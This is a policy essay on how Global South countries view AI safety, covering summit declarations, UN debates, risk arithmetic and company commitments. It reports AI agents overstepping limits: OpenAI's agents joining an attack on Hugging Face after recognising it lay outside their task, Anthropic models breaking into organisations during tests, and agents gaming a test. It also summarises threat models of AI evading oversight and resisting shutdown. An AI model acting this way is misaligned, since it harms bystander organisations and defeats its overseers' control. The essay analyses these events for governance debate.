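Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a master's student at the University of New South Wales, told an online event in February 2025 that the AI safety movement had failed and become a "technological theology" that ignores present harms while it chases undefined futures (transcript in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*, 2025). Kereopa-Yorke said that safety for the Pacific meant "controlling present damage", above all the electricity and water that data centres use while the sea rises. The complaint about water would be familiar in Morocco.

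*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that fear of extinction helps the companies that profit from AI by distracting regulators and the public from a few firms' growing hold over the economy and computing power. The article ranks risks by how much evidence there is for them and how tractable they are, placing observed harms, such as those to workers, at the first level. This ranking is a sensible guide to familiar dangers, but a new danger will always start near the bottom. The article also covers evidence only up to 2025.

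Even people who want poor countries to take loss of control seriously admit that these countries have little power over it. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) consider the options in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. A government can block a dangerous model, but people will reach it through a virtual private network. It can try to restrict the computing power that runs the model, but it would struggle to find the right data centre, which may be in another country. When they wrote the paper, Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated how people were using AI.

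Safety rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead, as Hussain argued in Pakistan about the cost of compliance. At the Brookings event, Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, a Kenyan safety group, raised the related problem of access. Frontier companies decide alone what to release and to whom, and the leading AI countries increasingly withhold information about advanced models in the name of national security. Chege values open models partly because African researchers can use them to study safety. A rule against releasing such models could therefore deprive people of both the models and a way to check their safety.

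This argument is about which rules to write, though, not whether the danger is real. A requirement to contain hacking agents during tests of the most capable models would apply almost entirely to the incumbents.

Another panellist, Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said officials he had spoken to in Southeast Asia mainly feared missing out on AI. That fear makes it hard to persuade them to take any precaution, however strong the evidence for it.

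### What makes a risk existential?

Aditya Singh and Daniel Vale, then doctoral students at Edinburgh and Leiden, question the idea of existential risk itself in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute. People usually picture such a risk as a single blow, like an asteroid. Singh and Vale use a broader account from the researchers Liu, Lauta and Maas, which considers three things: the hazard, or source of danger; exposure, or how much of a society the hazard reaches; and vulnerability, or how badly the hazard harms what it reaches.

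A hypothetical example shows how much difference this makes. A runaway agent disables a widely used hospital program for ten days in two countries of the same size. Hospitals in country A have paper records, spare staff and a second supplier. Hospitals in country B have none of these, but fewer of them use the program.

| | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency patients during the ten days | 20,000 | 20,000 |
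| Exposure: share in hospitals that use the program | 60% | 30% |
| Vulnerability: extra chance that such a patient dies | 0.1% | 2% |
| Extra deaths | 12 | 120 |

The number of deaths is the product of the three rows above it. Country B is half as exposed as country A but still loses ten times as many people. If it adopts the program as widely as country A without buying any backups, the next failure will kill 240 people.

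Singh and Vale apply the idea to harms they consider present or near. United Nations experts reported in 2021 that autonomous weapons had attacked retreating forces in Libya. Chatbots threatened call centre jobs in the Philippines, where laid-off workers have little social insurance. Poor countries also take in much of the world's electronic waste, and Singh and Vale cite an article on its effects in Seelampur, a district of Delhi. They conclude that "far-off AI apocalypses" distract from these harms, which they judge to be as grave as the ones existential-risk researchers predict.

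The examples are serious, but they don't support the comparison. Losing a call centre industry could ruin many families without threatening the survival of a people, and Singh and Vale offer no estimate that would put it on the same scale as extinction. They also argue from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's own definition of existential catastrophe, which includes a future where humanity reaches technological maturity in a hopelessly flawed way. Singh and Vale say a future that avoids a hostile superintelligence but brings ecological collapse and mass misery should qualify. That seems right if the misery is permanent and on that scale, but extinction would then be one of several catastrophes to prevent rather than a distraction.

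Their framework arguably supports the opposite conclusion. If weak hospitals turn a moderate hazard into a disaster, they will also do so when the hazard is a runaway AI agent. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three concepts to argue for testing frontier models for severe risks. One of its nine authors, Chinasa Okolo, moderated the Brookings event and had criticised the field's focus on existential risk. These positions are compatible, since one can think the debate neglects poor countries and also want models tested for the worst outcomes in those countries.

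Ireri and colleagues count a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs a country 5% of its annual output. It must also come suddenly, and it must be something that would not have happened without frontier AI. By comparison, Anthropic and OpenAI set their economic thresholds at hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 150% of Kenya's yearly output and 6% of Britain's. Nepal produces little more than $40 billion a year, so a disaster confined to Nepal could wreck the economy and still fall far short of the companies' figure. (It could still count if it killed thousands, because the companies use deaths as an alternative test.)

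The comparison between Kenya and Britain assumes that both countries lose the same amount, and it shows how much harder it is for a poor country to absorb that loss. The same cyberattack would probably destroy less in Kenya because there is less to destroy, so the figures don't show that a poor country would suffer a loss of that size.

Ireri and colleagues found no form of misalignment specific to Africa. A model that exploits a flaw in its scoring will do so in Lagos as readily as in London. But unfamiliar languages and working conditions can expose faults that tests elsewhere missed. A country without frontier models therefore benefits from alignment research done abroad, and its own testers might find failures that researchers in San Francisco would not think to look for.

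### Six reasons to care

Abungu and colleagues make the fullest case for worrying, giving six reasons. By "highly capable AI" they mean the models that experts expected, at the end of 2024, to appear in five to ten years. These would match or surpass people at most economically valuable work and pursue long-term goals with little supervision. The whole paper relies on that forecast to some degree, but some of the six reasons would still hold if it were wrong.

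The first concern is jobs. Poor countries have long competed by offering cheap labour. If AI can do the work of a programmer in India or a telephone agent in Tunisia, companies may bring the work home and automate it. Better robots could later do the same to factory work, which would matter a great deal in Bangladesh because of its garment industry. The economist Daron Acemoglu also thinks labour-replacing AI is a greater threat to workers in developing countries, according to Global Issues' *The Risks Artificial Intelligence Pose for the Global South* (2025). Companies already use chatbots for customer service, so only the number of jobs lost is a forecast, but the threat to factory jobs is more speculative.

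Abungu and colleagues argue that AI makes wars easier to start and escalate. Leaders risk fewer soldiers, small groups gain weapons that once needed skilled operators, and automated systems can react to each other's mistakes faster than anyone can intervene. Some scholars object that armed groups in poor countries won't get the best systems. Abungu and colleagues reply that foreign governments already supply drones to both sides in wars such as Sudan's, that smugglers move them too, and that prices fall. Drones and targeting software are already in use, but the risks from new biological weapons and fully autonomous swarms are still forecasts.

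AI could also make dictatorships easier to run and help them last longer. A government could use AI agents to monitor dissidents indefinitely, threaten them and delete their posts. If its weapons never refused an order, a ruler would not have to worry about soldiers refusing. Abungu and colleagues name Bangladesh, Egypt and Pakistan among countries with a history of repressive rule, and point out that courts and privacy laws in the Global South are often too weak to protect people. Police already use facial recognition, in Karachi for example, so the forecast is about how much more of this work will be automated.

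The section on manipulation is weaker. According to this section, an AI system that knows a user well and talks like a friend could change the user's beliefs, and people in poorer countries are easier targets because they trust technology more and have had less schooling. The evidence on schooling comes from research on scientific misinformation and from literacy rates in sub-Saharan Africa. Neither shows that people in Pakistan are easier to manipulate than people in Britain. The high trust in technology found in surveys may also reflect who answers them.

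Abungu and colleagues also expect Western values to spread with the models. Developers train models mostly on Western text and then adjust them using people's judgements of good and bad answers. One study found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more secular answers than GPT-3, and attributed the change to that adjustment. The bias is already observable, but Abungu and colleagues also predict that people will use AI for so much that they can't avoid its values, and that training on local data will not change those values much.

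Only the last reason is about loss of control. Developers cannot yet specify exactly what they want, and human graders sometimes reward the wrong behaviour. A model might therefore learn a goal nobody intended, and learn that avoiding shutdown, gathering resources and gaining power help it reach that goal. In the worst case, everyone dies. Abungu and colleagues add that this would be especially unjust to people who gained little from the technology, and that many communities' traditions require care for future generations. Of all the reasons, this one depends most on forecasts and is the least specific to the Global South, since extinction would affect every region.

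The reasons to worry don't all call for the same remedy. A breakthrough in alignment would make mass death less likely, because that catastrophe happens only if the AI disobeys. But it could help a dictator run the automated police state, which works only if the AI obeys. A government that accepts both arguments has to support research on control and also limit what its own police may do with the result.

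### Do safety and innovation conflict?

Iluobe and Selvan call the trade-off between safety and innovation "largely artificial". Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) make the same argument with examples in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*. M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile payment service, spread because its users trusted it to be secure. The Philippines spent more than $2 billion on a nuclear plant at Bataan that never operated, partly because the planners ignored local risks. In 2022, criminals attacked more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica with ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, causing damage equal to about 2.4% of the country's annual output.

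Costa Rica is the best of these examples. It shows that a small country can suffer badly from software it had no part in making, and that backups and basic security would have been a good investment. The other two are less clear. Kenya's central bank let M-PESA start in 2007 without a dedicated law on mobile money, so M-PESA is also an example of allowing a service first and regulating it later. The finished plant at Bataan stood idle partly because people feared it was unsafe, which looks like a conflict between safety and use. Wiaterek and colleagues also report that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of their output in 2021, "or $4.12 billion". Those figures can't both be right, because $4.12 billion is about 3% of Kenya's output alone.

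Precautions pay for themselves when the organisation taking them would otherwise bear the loss. For example, a bank that tests a lending model before using it avoids bad loans. The argument that safety attracts customers by building trust is weaker than it looks, because Wiaterek and colleagues themselves say that public trust in AI is already high in these countries. If people will use a system anyway, a company gains few customers by making it safer.

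The conflict is sharpest when making a model safer means delaying its use. For example, a clinic in rural Nepal might have no doctor but have access to a model that is right nine times out of ten. A year of testing might prevent some terrible mistakes, but patients would go without the model's help for that year. Whether waiting would lead to more deaths than using the model immediately depends on the model and on what the patients would do without it, and no general principle settles the question.

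Tests also cost money, which Ireri and colleagues call a "safety tax" on African institutions. They estimate that a project using 50 million tokens of a leading model's output, at $10 per million, could cost $6,000 a month. At that price, 50 million tokens cost $500, which would come to $6,000 over a year, so the cost may be lower than they suggest. Running the largest open-weight models on second-hand machines costs between $40,000 and $300,000. Pakistan's government proposed about $650,000 for the first year of its entire AI programme, and the most expensive of those machines would take almost half of that.

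### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Since July 2026, people have been able to describe the systems that safety researchers wanted to control, although in 2025 it was fair to say that nobody could. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it lay outside their assigned tasks. Singh and Vale called the danger far off, and Kereopa-Yorke called it undefined, before anything like this had happened. They may still be right about extinction, which the incidents did not make any easier to observe.

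The belief that only countries with laboratories need to worry has weakened most, because Hugging Face and the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into were bystanders. Hugging Face had skilled engineers who could work around the commercial models' refusals, whereas many ministries have nobody who could. This supports the argument about vulnerability, although no published account measures how a hospital or tax office in a poorer country would have coped.

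It is uncertain how often such incidents happen. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and missed one of the four break-ins it now knows of. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no more. Four in 141,000 is roughly one in 35,000. This rate is more useful than one based on all 481 million transcripts, because most of the others presumably gave the model no chance to reach the internet. A low rate is only partly reassuring, because companies run hundreds of thousands of tests and one failure can involve hundreds of agents.

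Britain's AI Security Institute, a skilled public tester, also had an incident, which it reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access with its safeguards off, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. This complicates the case for building national testing centres, because a new institute in Rabat or Islamabad that ran hacking agents would bring into the country a hazard that it currently faces only from abroad.

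The argument that these countries have little influence over frontier AI still holds, and may be stronger. OpenAI chose to invite outside investigators in, and Anthropic chose to sign an agreement giving METR wide access for an initial eight weeks, but a regulator in Delhi had no right to demand either. Budgets are still small, and an agent's attack on a company abroad did nothing to help the woman in Swat.

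The incidents happened inside leading companies, which weakens the claim that safety rules are mainly a way to hold back newcomers. But Hugging Face's trouble with commercial models is a real example of the access problem that worries Chege.

Some of the forecasts by Abungu and colleagues came true early. They expected highly autonomous systems between about 2029 and 2034, but in 2026 agents kept a joint operation going for days without direction. They gave a program that won a game by exploiting glitches instead of playing well as an example of minor misalignment, and OpenAI's agents did much the same on a far larger scale. The next steps in their argument, in which an AI system seeks power for its own purposes and people die in large numbers, are still forecasts, because the agents were only trying to pass a test. The incidents make their warnings about cyberattacks in war look more credible,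 but have no bearing on their warnings about jobs, culture or manipulation.

### Agreeing on the danger and disagreeing on the budget

Some of the remaining disagreement is about facts, and evidence could narrow it. Nobody knows how likely it is that a loss of control will kill large numbers of people, how well hospitals and banks in the nine countries would cope, or whether anything a small state does would change a laboratory's behaviour. The rest of the disagreement is about what a government owes to whom, which more evidence about AI would not resolve.

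A hypothetical example shows how the two differ. A country of 40 million people can fund only one of three programmes. An AI catastrophe, if it happened, would kill 1% of people everywhere, including 400,000 in this country. Clinics for mothers would certainly save 200 lives over ten years. Backups and emergency plans for hospitals, power and payments would cut the deaths in a catastrophe by 5%. Diplomacy aimed at foreign laboratories would make a catastrophe less likely by one part in 10,000.

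Suppose the chance of it over those ten years is p. The backups would then save an expected 400,000 × 0.05 × p lives, or 20,000p. At a chance of one in a thousand that is 20 lives, and the clinics are clearly better. At one in ten it is 2,000, and the backups are. The two are equal at one in a hundred. Two officials who disagree about p therefore have a factual dispute that matters. (The sum is unfair to the backups, which would also help during ordinary floods, power cuts and ransomware attacks.)

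At that same one-in-a-hundred chance, the diplomacy would save an expected 80 lives across a world of eight billion people, but only 0.4 in the country itself, which makes it look absurd if only the country's own people count. Whether a poor country should count foreigners or people not yet born when it sets its health budget is a moral question. Whether it should prefer saving 200 lives for certain to saving a larger expected number is also a moral question, so an official in Dhaka can accept every finding about OpenAI's agents and still choose to fund the clinics.

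The comparison changes again if the catastrophe is extinction, because paper records and spare generators would save nobody and only prevention would help. A government whose main fear is extinction would have to spend its money on influencing other countries' laboratories, where each dollar probably achieves the least.

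## What have these countries asked for at the AI summits and the United Nations?

Governments can try to influence foreign laboratories at the AI summits, which began in 2023, or at the United Nations. The nine countries have mostly used these meetings to ask for access to AI, models that work in their languages and a say in the rules. Of the nine, only India has signed summit texts about losing control of frontier models. It signed two, but the summit it later hosted left the subject out.

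### Bletchley and Seoul

At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also said that companies building unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. India was the only one of the nine countries to take part.

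The Bletchley Declaration covered more than catastrophic risks. The signatories mentioned food security, education, bias and privacy before they discussed frontier models, and later in the text they welcomed help for developing countries that want to build their own AI capacity. At least until New Delhi, later summits changed the emphasis on each subject more than the list of subjects.

On the first day of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leaders from ten countries and the EU issued a declaration and the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). None of the nine countries was among them. On the second day, ministers from the EU and 27 countries, including India, agreed on the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

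The ministers' statement described loss of control more precisely than any other summit text that India has signed. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it was able or inclined "to evade human oversight", for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies to set the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. They also wanted safety tests to take account of the world's cultures and languages, which was India's main theme two years later.

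In Seoul, India signed the ministers' statement but not the leaders' declaration. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from Carnegie India, list India among the notable absentees, which is true only of the declaration. By signing the statement, India endorsed a fair description of the problem two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Signing committed India to little, because the ministers agreed to promote outside evaluations for frontier models developed in their own countries, and India had no such models.

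### Who signed in Paris and New Delhi

The AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris gave much more attention to jobs, energy use, open models and market concentration. The signatories of its statement still wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and praised the first two summits, but the statement omits the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. The United States and Britain refused to sign. According to Singh and colleagues, Britain thought the statement did too little about national security, while the American vice president wanted to talk about opportunities.

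A year later, the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi ended with a declaration that both countries signed, as did China and Russia.

| Text | All signatories | Signatories among the nine countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined later) | India |
| Seoul leaders' texts, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | India |
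| Paris statement, February 2025 (Canadian government's list) | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | India, Morocco |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | India, Bangladesh, Nepal, Sri Lanka, Egypt, Morocco |

Pakistan, Tunisia and Algeria signed none of these texts, but this is poor evidence of what they think. The early summits were small, and Pakistan would have had reasons to stay away from a summit meant to showcase India, held nine months after the two countries fought each other, whatever it thought of the wording. Signing is only slightly better evidence. Nepal's signature on the mild New Delhi text shows that its government had no strong objection to it, but is hardly any evidence of which risks the government fears.

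Reports give different numbers of signatories for the AI Impact Summit's New Delhi Declaration because countries kept joining. The Indian government counted 88 countries and organisations on 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). An earlier copy of the declaration on an Indian embassy's website has 89 names. The foreign ministry's list now has 92, and Colombia seems to have been the last to join. The 92 are made up of 90 countries and two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries). Singh and colleagues write of 92 countries plus both organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

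### What is in the New Delhi Declaration?

India organised the summit around seven themes, which it called chakras. Most of them produced a document or a platform that countries can use if they like:

- human capital, with principles for retraining workers;
- access for social empowerment, with a platform for sharing what has worked;
- secure and trusted AI, with the Trusted AI Commons, the collection of testing tools that Balaraman Ravindran's working group proposed;
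- resilience, innovation and efficiency, with principles for AI that uses less energy;
- science, with a network of research institutions;
- democratising AI resources, with a charter on access to things like computing power and data;
- economic growth and social good, with the Global AI Impact Commons, a library of AI projects that other countries could copy.

The library is the most practical of these. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that African courts are now trying out. Singh and colleagues point out that both places inherited the common law and that the tool needs few resources, so it travels well. They would also like the library to include failures, which seems right, since a ministry deciding whether to buy a system learns at least as much from a project that somebody abandoned. (Carnegie India helped to build the library.)

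The declaration is about two pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. In it, countries mostly "recognize" or "take note of" things. The charter on AI resources was the closest the summit came to addressing complaints about dependence, but only 25 countries and organisations endorsed it.

The part on secure and trusted AI is two short paragraphs long. The signatories "recognize the importance of security in AI systems", and of voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". They say it remains important to understand "the potential security aspects", but don't explain what those aspects are.

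Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in the four main declarations and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. Word counts are crude, but a closer reading supports this one. The New Delhi signatories do not mention frontier models, weapons, human oversight, bias, privacy, deepfakes, fraud, surveillance or any special responsibility of developers. The words "risk" and "harm" do not appear in the text. The downsides the signatories do mention are AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources and, more indirectly, the need to retrain workers.

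The declaration drops both catastrophic risk and present harms, so the usual complaint that New Delhi gave up on the first to deal with the second is only half right.

### The two company commitments

On 19 February, the Indian government also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which 13 companies had signed. *The Big Picture* (2026), a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group, names most of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

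Under the first commitment, companies will publish, before the next summit, anonymous, aggregated figures on how people use their models. These figures are meant to help governments see how AI is affecting jobs, skills and productivity. Under the second, companies will strengthen their tests of how models perform in different languages and cultures, especially those that existing tests neglect. They can report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme in which developers answer standard questions about their practices.

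Neither commitment requires a company to fix anything. A developer could find that its model gives dangerous medical advice in Sinhala, improve its Sinhala test and leave the model unchanged. The Indian ministry's wording, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, also allows "flexibility" in the choice of tools and methods. This is a weakness, given the trouble researchers have had with AI graders, because two companies could test the same language in different ways and publish results that nobody can compare.

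Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the language commitment as a "massive step forward" but fear that companies will treat it as a formality. (One of the four writers, Jhalak Kakkar, heads the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi.) They warn against simply translating English tests. For example, tuberculosis is common in India and rare in much of the West, so a translated health test may leave out questions that an Indian patient with a cough would ask. They want local experts to help write the tests, researchers independent of the companies to run them, and companies to publish the detailed results. They also want companies to promise not to threaten those researchers with legal action.

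It is hard to credit the commitments for what companies have done since February. OpenAI has been the most active in publishing usage figures. It released *How India uses ChatGPT* the day after the announcement, so the work must have started earlier. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed on 30 June, and *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026) later added comparisons across 111 countries, with data that anyone can download. These releases are just what companies promised in the first commitment, but OpenAI already had a research team producing such figures and might well have published them anyway.

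Anthropic's brief on India has the same problem, because it uses data that Anthropic collected in November 2025. The brief reports that India accounted for 5.8% of Claude.ai use, second only to the United States.

On languages, Anthropic announced a few days before the commitments that it was building tests for farming and legal questions with the Indian data organisation Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project. It had already spent six months improving its training data in ten languages widely spoken in India. Two of them, Bengali and Urdu, are also the main languages of public life in Bangladesh and Pakistan, so work done for the Indian market may also benefit people there. The ten do not include Nepali, Sinhala or Arabic.

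No company seems to have published a progress report specifically on the two commitments. The companies have until the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

### Did New Delhi widen safety or drop it?

Carnegie India's researchers hold the more favourable view. They say the first summits focused on how to build frontier models safely, while India raised the question of who gets to use AI and who controls the resources behind it. Singh writes that New Delhi established development as a legitimate basis for cooperation rather than something to deal with "after the questions of safety". Tejas Bharadwaj, who wrote the essay on safety, thinks the discussion matured as it moved from existential threats to whether people can trust a system, and that India broadened the earlier focus to include security.

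Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, thinks the summit avoided the subject. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that people discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has long warned about loss of control, however, told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

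Brakel is right about the declaration. His list starts with child safety, which is a present harm as much as a frontier risk, so he is not only asking for more attention to extinction. The claim that India broadened the meaning of safety would be much stronger if the declaration named even one harm to the people this was supposed to include. It offers victims of deepfakes no more than it offers researchers who worry about runaway agents. Critics at the AI Now Institute, who care most about affected communities, were also dissatisfied with the New Delhi summit.

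The favourable reading fits the rest of the summit better. Testing models in neglected languages extends safety work to people it had missed, if companies do it properly. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes side events on how to test models whose abilities exceed what existing tests can measure, and notes that Yoshua Bengio presented the *International AI Safety Report* there. On this account, safety work continued in the practical form of testing and standards. The sixteen companies that made safety commitments in Seoul did not withdraw them in New Delhi.

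The declaration also can't be read simply as what poorer countries want, because the American government had its own reasons to prefer a text without the word "safety". At the Paris summit its vice president had mocked "hand-wringing about safety", and in New Delhi the White House's Michael Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States had dropped "safety" from the name of its own. With a stronger text, India would probably have lost some of its most important signatures. Outsiders cannot tell how much the omission of frontier risk reflects Indian priorities and how much it reflects the wish to have both the United States and China sign.

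The United States responded to worries about dependence by offering more American technology. Kratsios told delegates that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology available, and that countries should not wait until they had tried and failed to build everything themselves. His government offered to help finance exports of American chips, cloud services and models. On 20 February India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the supply of chips and minerals. India was therefore pursuing guaranteed access, much as Rudra Chaudhuri would recommend in May, through a deal with Washington. The deal may be good policy for India but does nothing for Nepal, whereas the summit's declaration referred to sharing AI's benefits with all humanity.

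### Morocco and the first resolution on AI

Morocco has been more prominent at the United Nations than at the summits. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, its first general resolution on AI. The United States led the drafting, and Morocco was an early sponsor. The resolution covers only civilian AI. It calls for safe, secure and trustworthy systems, and for help to countries that are falling behind. Morocco and the United States then set up a group of member states in New York to promote AI for sustainable development.

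That combination suits Morocco, which wants both foreign investment in data centres and more say in the rules. The resolution is not binding, so it is also consistent with Ahmed Rahhou's decision not to impose legal duties on companies like OpenAI. But sponsoring a resolution does not show which parts of the text a country cares about.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Ravindran sits on the panel, and he may not be the only member from these regions. Members serve as individuals, so he does not represent India. The panel could still matter a good deal to the nine countries, because only India's government among them nominated an expert to advise on the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel answers to all UN members, so it gives the other eight countries a source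 of evidence that they had some part in setting up.

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, according to the United Nations (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports delegations from 163 countries, far more than have endorsed any summit declaration. Its list of recurring themes includes the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, computing power and skills, human rights, child protection, and international cooperation, but not loss of control. Delegates wanted developing countries to be able to build and govern AI as well as use it.

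The best argument for including the subject was the July break-in, which the delegates could not have known about because Hugging Face had not yet disclosed it. The next session, in New York in May 2027, will show whether the subject has become a higher priority.

Morocco made the most specific contribution on record among the nine governments when Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni asked who is responsible for a network of AI agents. Her question was more closely related to the July incidents than anything in the New Delhi Declaration.

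There is much less evidence of what India, Pakistan and Egypt have asked for. CADE's account of the chairs' summary does not attribute requests to particular countries. The closest substitute is the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The South Centre is a Geneva policy organisation that belongs to developing countries, including these three. It told the Dialogue that for the Global South, AI is "first and foremost a development issue". It warned that countries could become locked into foreign AI, including systems trained on their own national data, and said that a handful of large economies could not decide the rules alone.

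This fits what officials in Delhi, Islamabad and Rabat say at home about dependence. But an organisation with dozens of members tends to say what none of them objects to, so its statement cannot show what Pakistan would ask for on its own. Pakistan has also joined the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization.

Campaigners used stronger language. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issue a* (2026) reports a joint statement in which two coalitions told the Dialogue that AI had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development" and blamed a few American and Chinese corporations. The Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi and its partner, the Global Network Initiative, were milder in their *MAP-AI Oral Input into the Global Dialogue Stakeholder Consultation* (2026). They wanted the Dialogue to rest on human rights and democratic values and to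 put the priorities of underrepresented groups first. That request would be awkward for several of the nine governments, which would rather discuss computing power than how their police use it.

Money may be the hardest thing to get. At the New Delhi summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund for AI with a target of $3 billion, according to The Asia Group. The fund, meant for all developing countries, would equal about 1.5% of the more than $200 billion that companies and investors announced for AI in India that week.

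### The safety institutes' network

Governments use the international network of AI safety institutes, which grew out of the leaders' meeting in Seoul, to compare methods for testing models. Its members at the first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In February 2026 Kenya was still described as the only member from the Global South, which would mean that none of the nine countries belonged. Membership may have changed since then, but there is no clear sign that any of the nine has joined.

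India is the obvious candidate to join the network of AI safety institutes, since the committee behind its 2025 guidelines expected India's AI Safety Institute to represent the country there. The institute's apparent lack of specialists may partly explain why India hasn't joined, though Kenya's membership suggests that a country doesn't need a large testing team to join. India's absence already puts it at a practical disadvantage, because institutes from other countries designed the network's tests in Telugu, an Indian language.

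## What do the differences mean for international coordination on safety?

Countries that build no frontier models have good reasons to exchange incident reports and test results with countries that do. They have less reason to accept a slowdown that others design, unless they get access to the models in return. People in India and Pakistan had to take a position on this in autumn 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted to slow down.

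### Calls to slow down, and the replies

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made his appeal on 12 September. He wrote that companies had become better at building powerful systems than at controlling them, and cited the attack on Hugging Face. He did not want to stop training. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first work inside the frontier laboratories. Companies would then coordinate on safety standards, and eventually someone would try to bring in China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him within hours.

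On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed a voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with executives from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies promised internal monitoring, external audits and board oversight, according to Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026). They also said they would try to stop their tools from hacking "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). None of the reported terms limits how fast the companies can develop AI.

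Analysts told CNA that India was not developing frontier AI anyway, so spreading the technology and managing its consequences was more urgent there. The Indian government likewise saw no reason to slow its own programme. People in the Indian AI industry advised against copying the American pact, Business Standard reported on 4 October. Amit Khanna of the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat wanted an Indian commitment to ensure that AI works in the country's languages and does not exploit people who know little about it. Ganesh Gopalan, head of the Indian developer Gnani.ai, wanted foreign frontier models to follow the same rules as Indian ones. That rule is reasonable, though he has an obvious interest in it because he competes with the companies that make those models.

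Srikanth Velamakanni, the chairman of Nasscom, India's software industry association, was more worried than the others. He said safety had to stay ahead of capability "to prevent catastrophic risks" and called voluntary measures necessary but "woefully insufficient". He also wanted India to help prevent the worst outcomes without its citizens losing access to frontier models. Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026), based on the same interviews, lists large cyberattacks and attacks on critical infrastructure among the experts' top concerns, along with deepfakes and fraud. So Indian industry, at least, seems to care about preventing catastrophe as well as adopting AI.

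Some Pakistanis doubted the motives behind the appeal. *Why the AI industry wants to be saved from itself* (The Express Tribune, 2026) argues that people who believed there was a 10% chance of extinction would not respond with a gradual, mostly voluntary plan that exempts military uses and keeps chips from China. On this view, the companies want to slow down because their revenue cannot justify their spending and because Americans have turned against data centres. Hussain had made a similar charge about the July disclosures.

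The plan could still be useful even if the motive behind it is selfish. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have stopped the test after the alarm on 27 June, whatever the company's reasons for allowing one in. The objection about military uses is harder to answer. In South Asia the most lethal scenarios involve armed forces, and a safety agreement that exempts the Pentagon would give Indian and Pakistani generals an easy reason to want the same exemption.

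The same writer calls the July attack an operational failure by engineers who left the agents unsupervised. That is a fair account of the engineers' part, but it doesn't explain why the agents carried on after recognising that the attack was outside their task.

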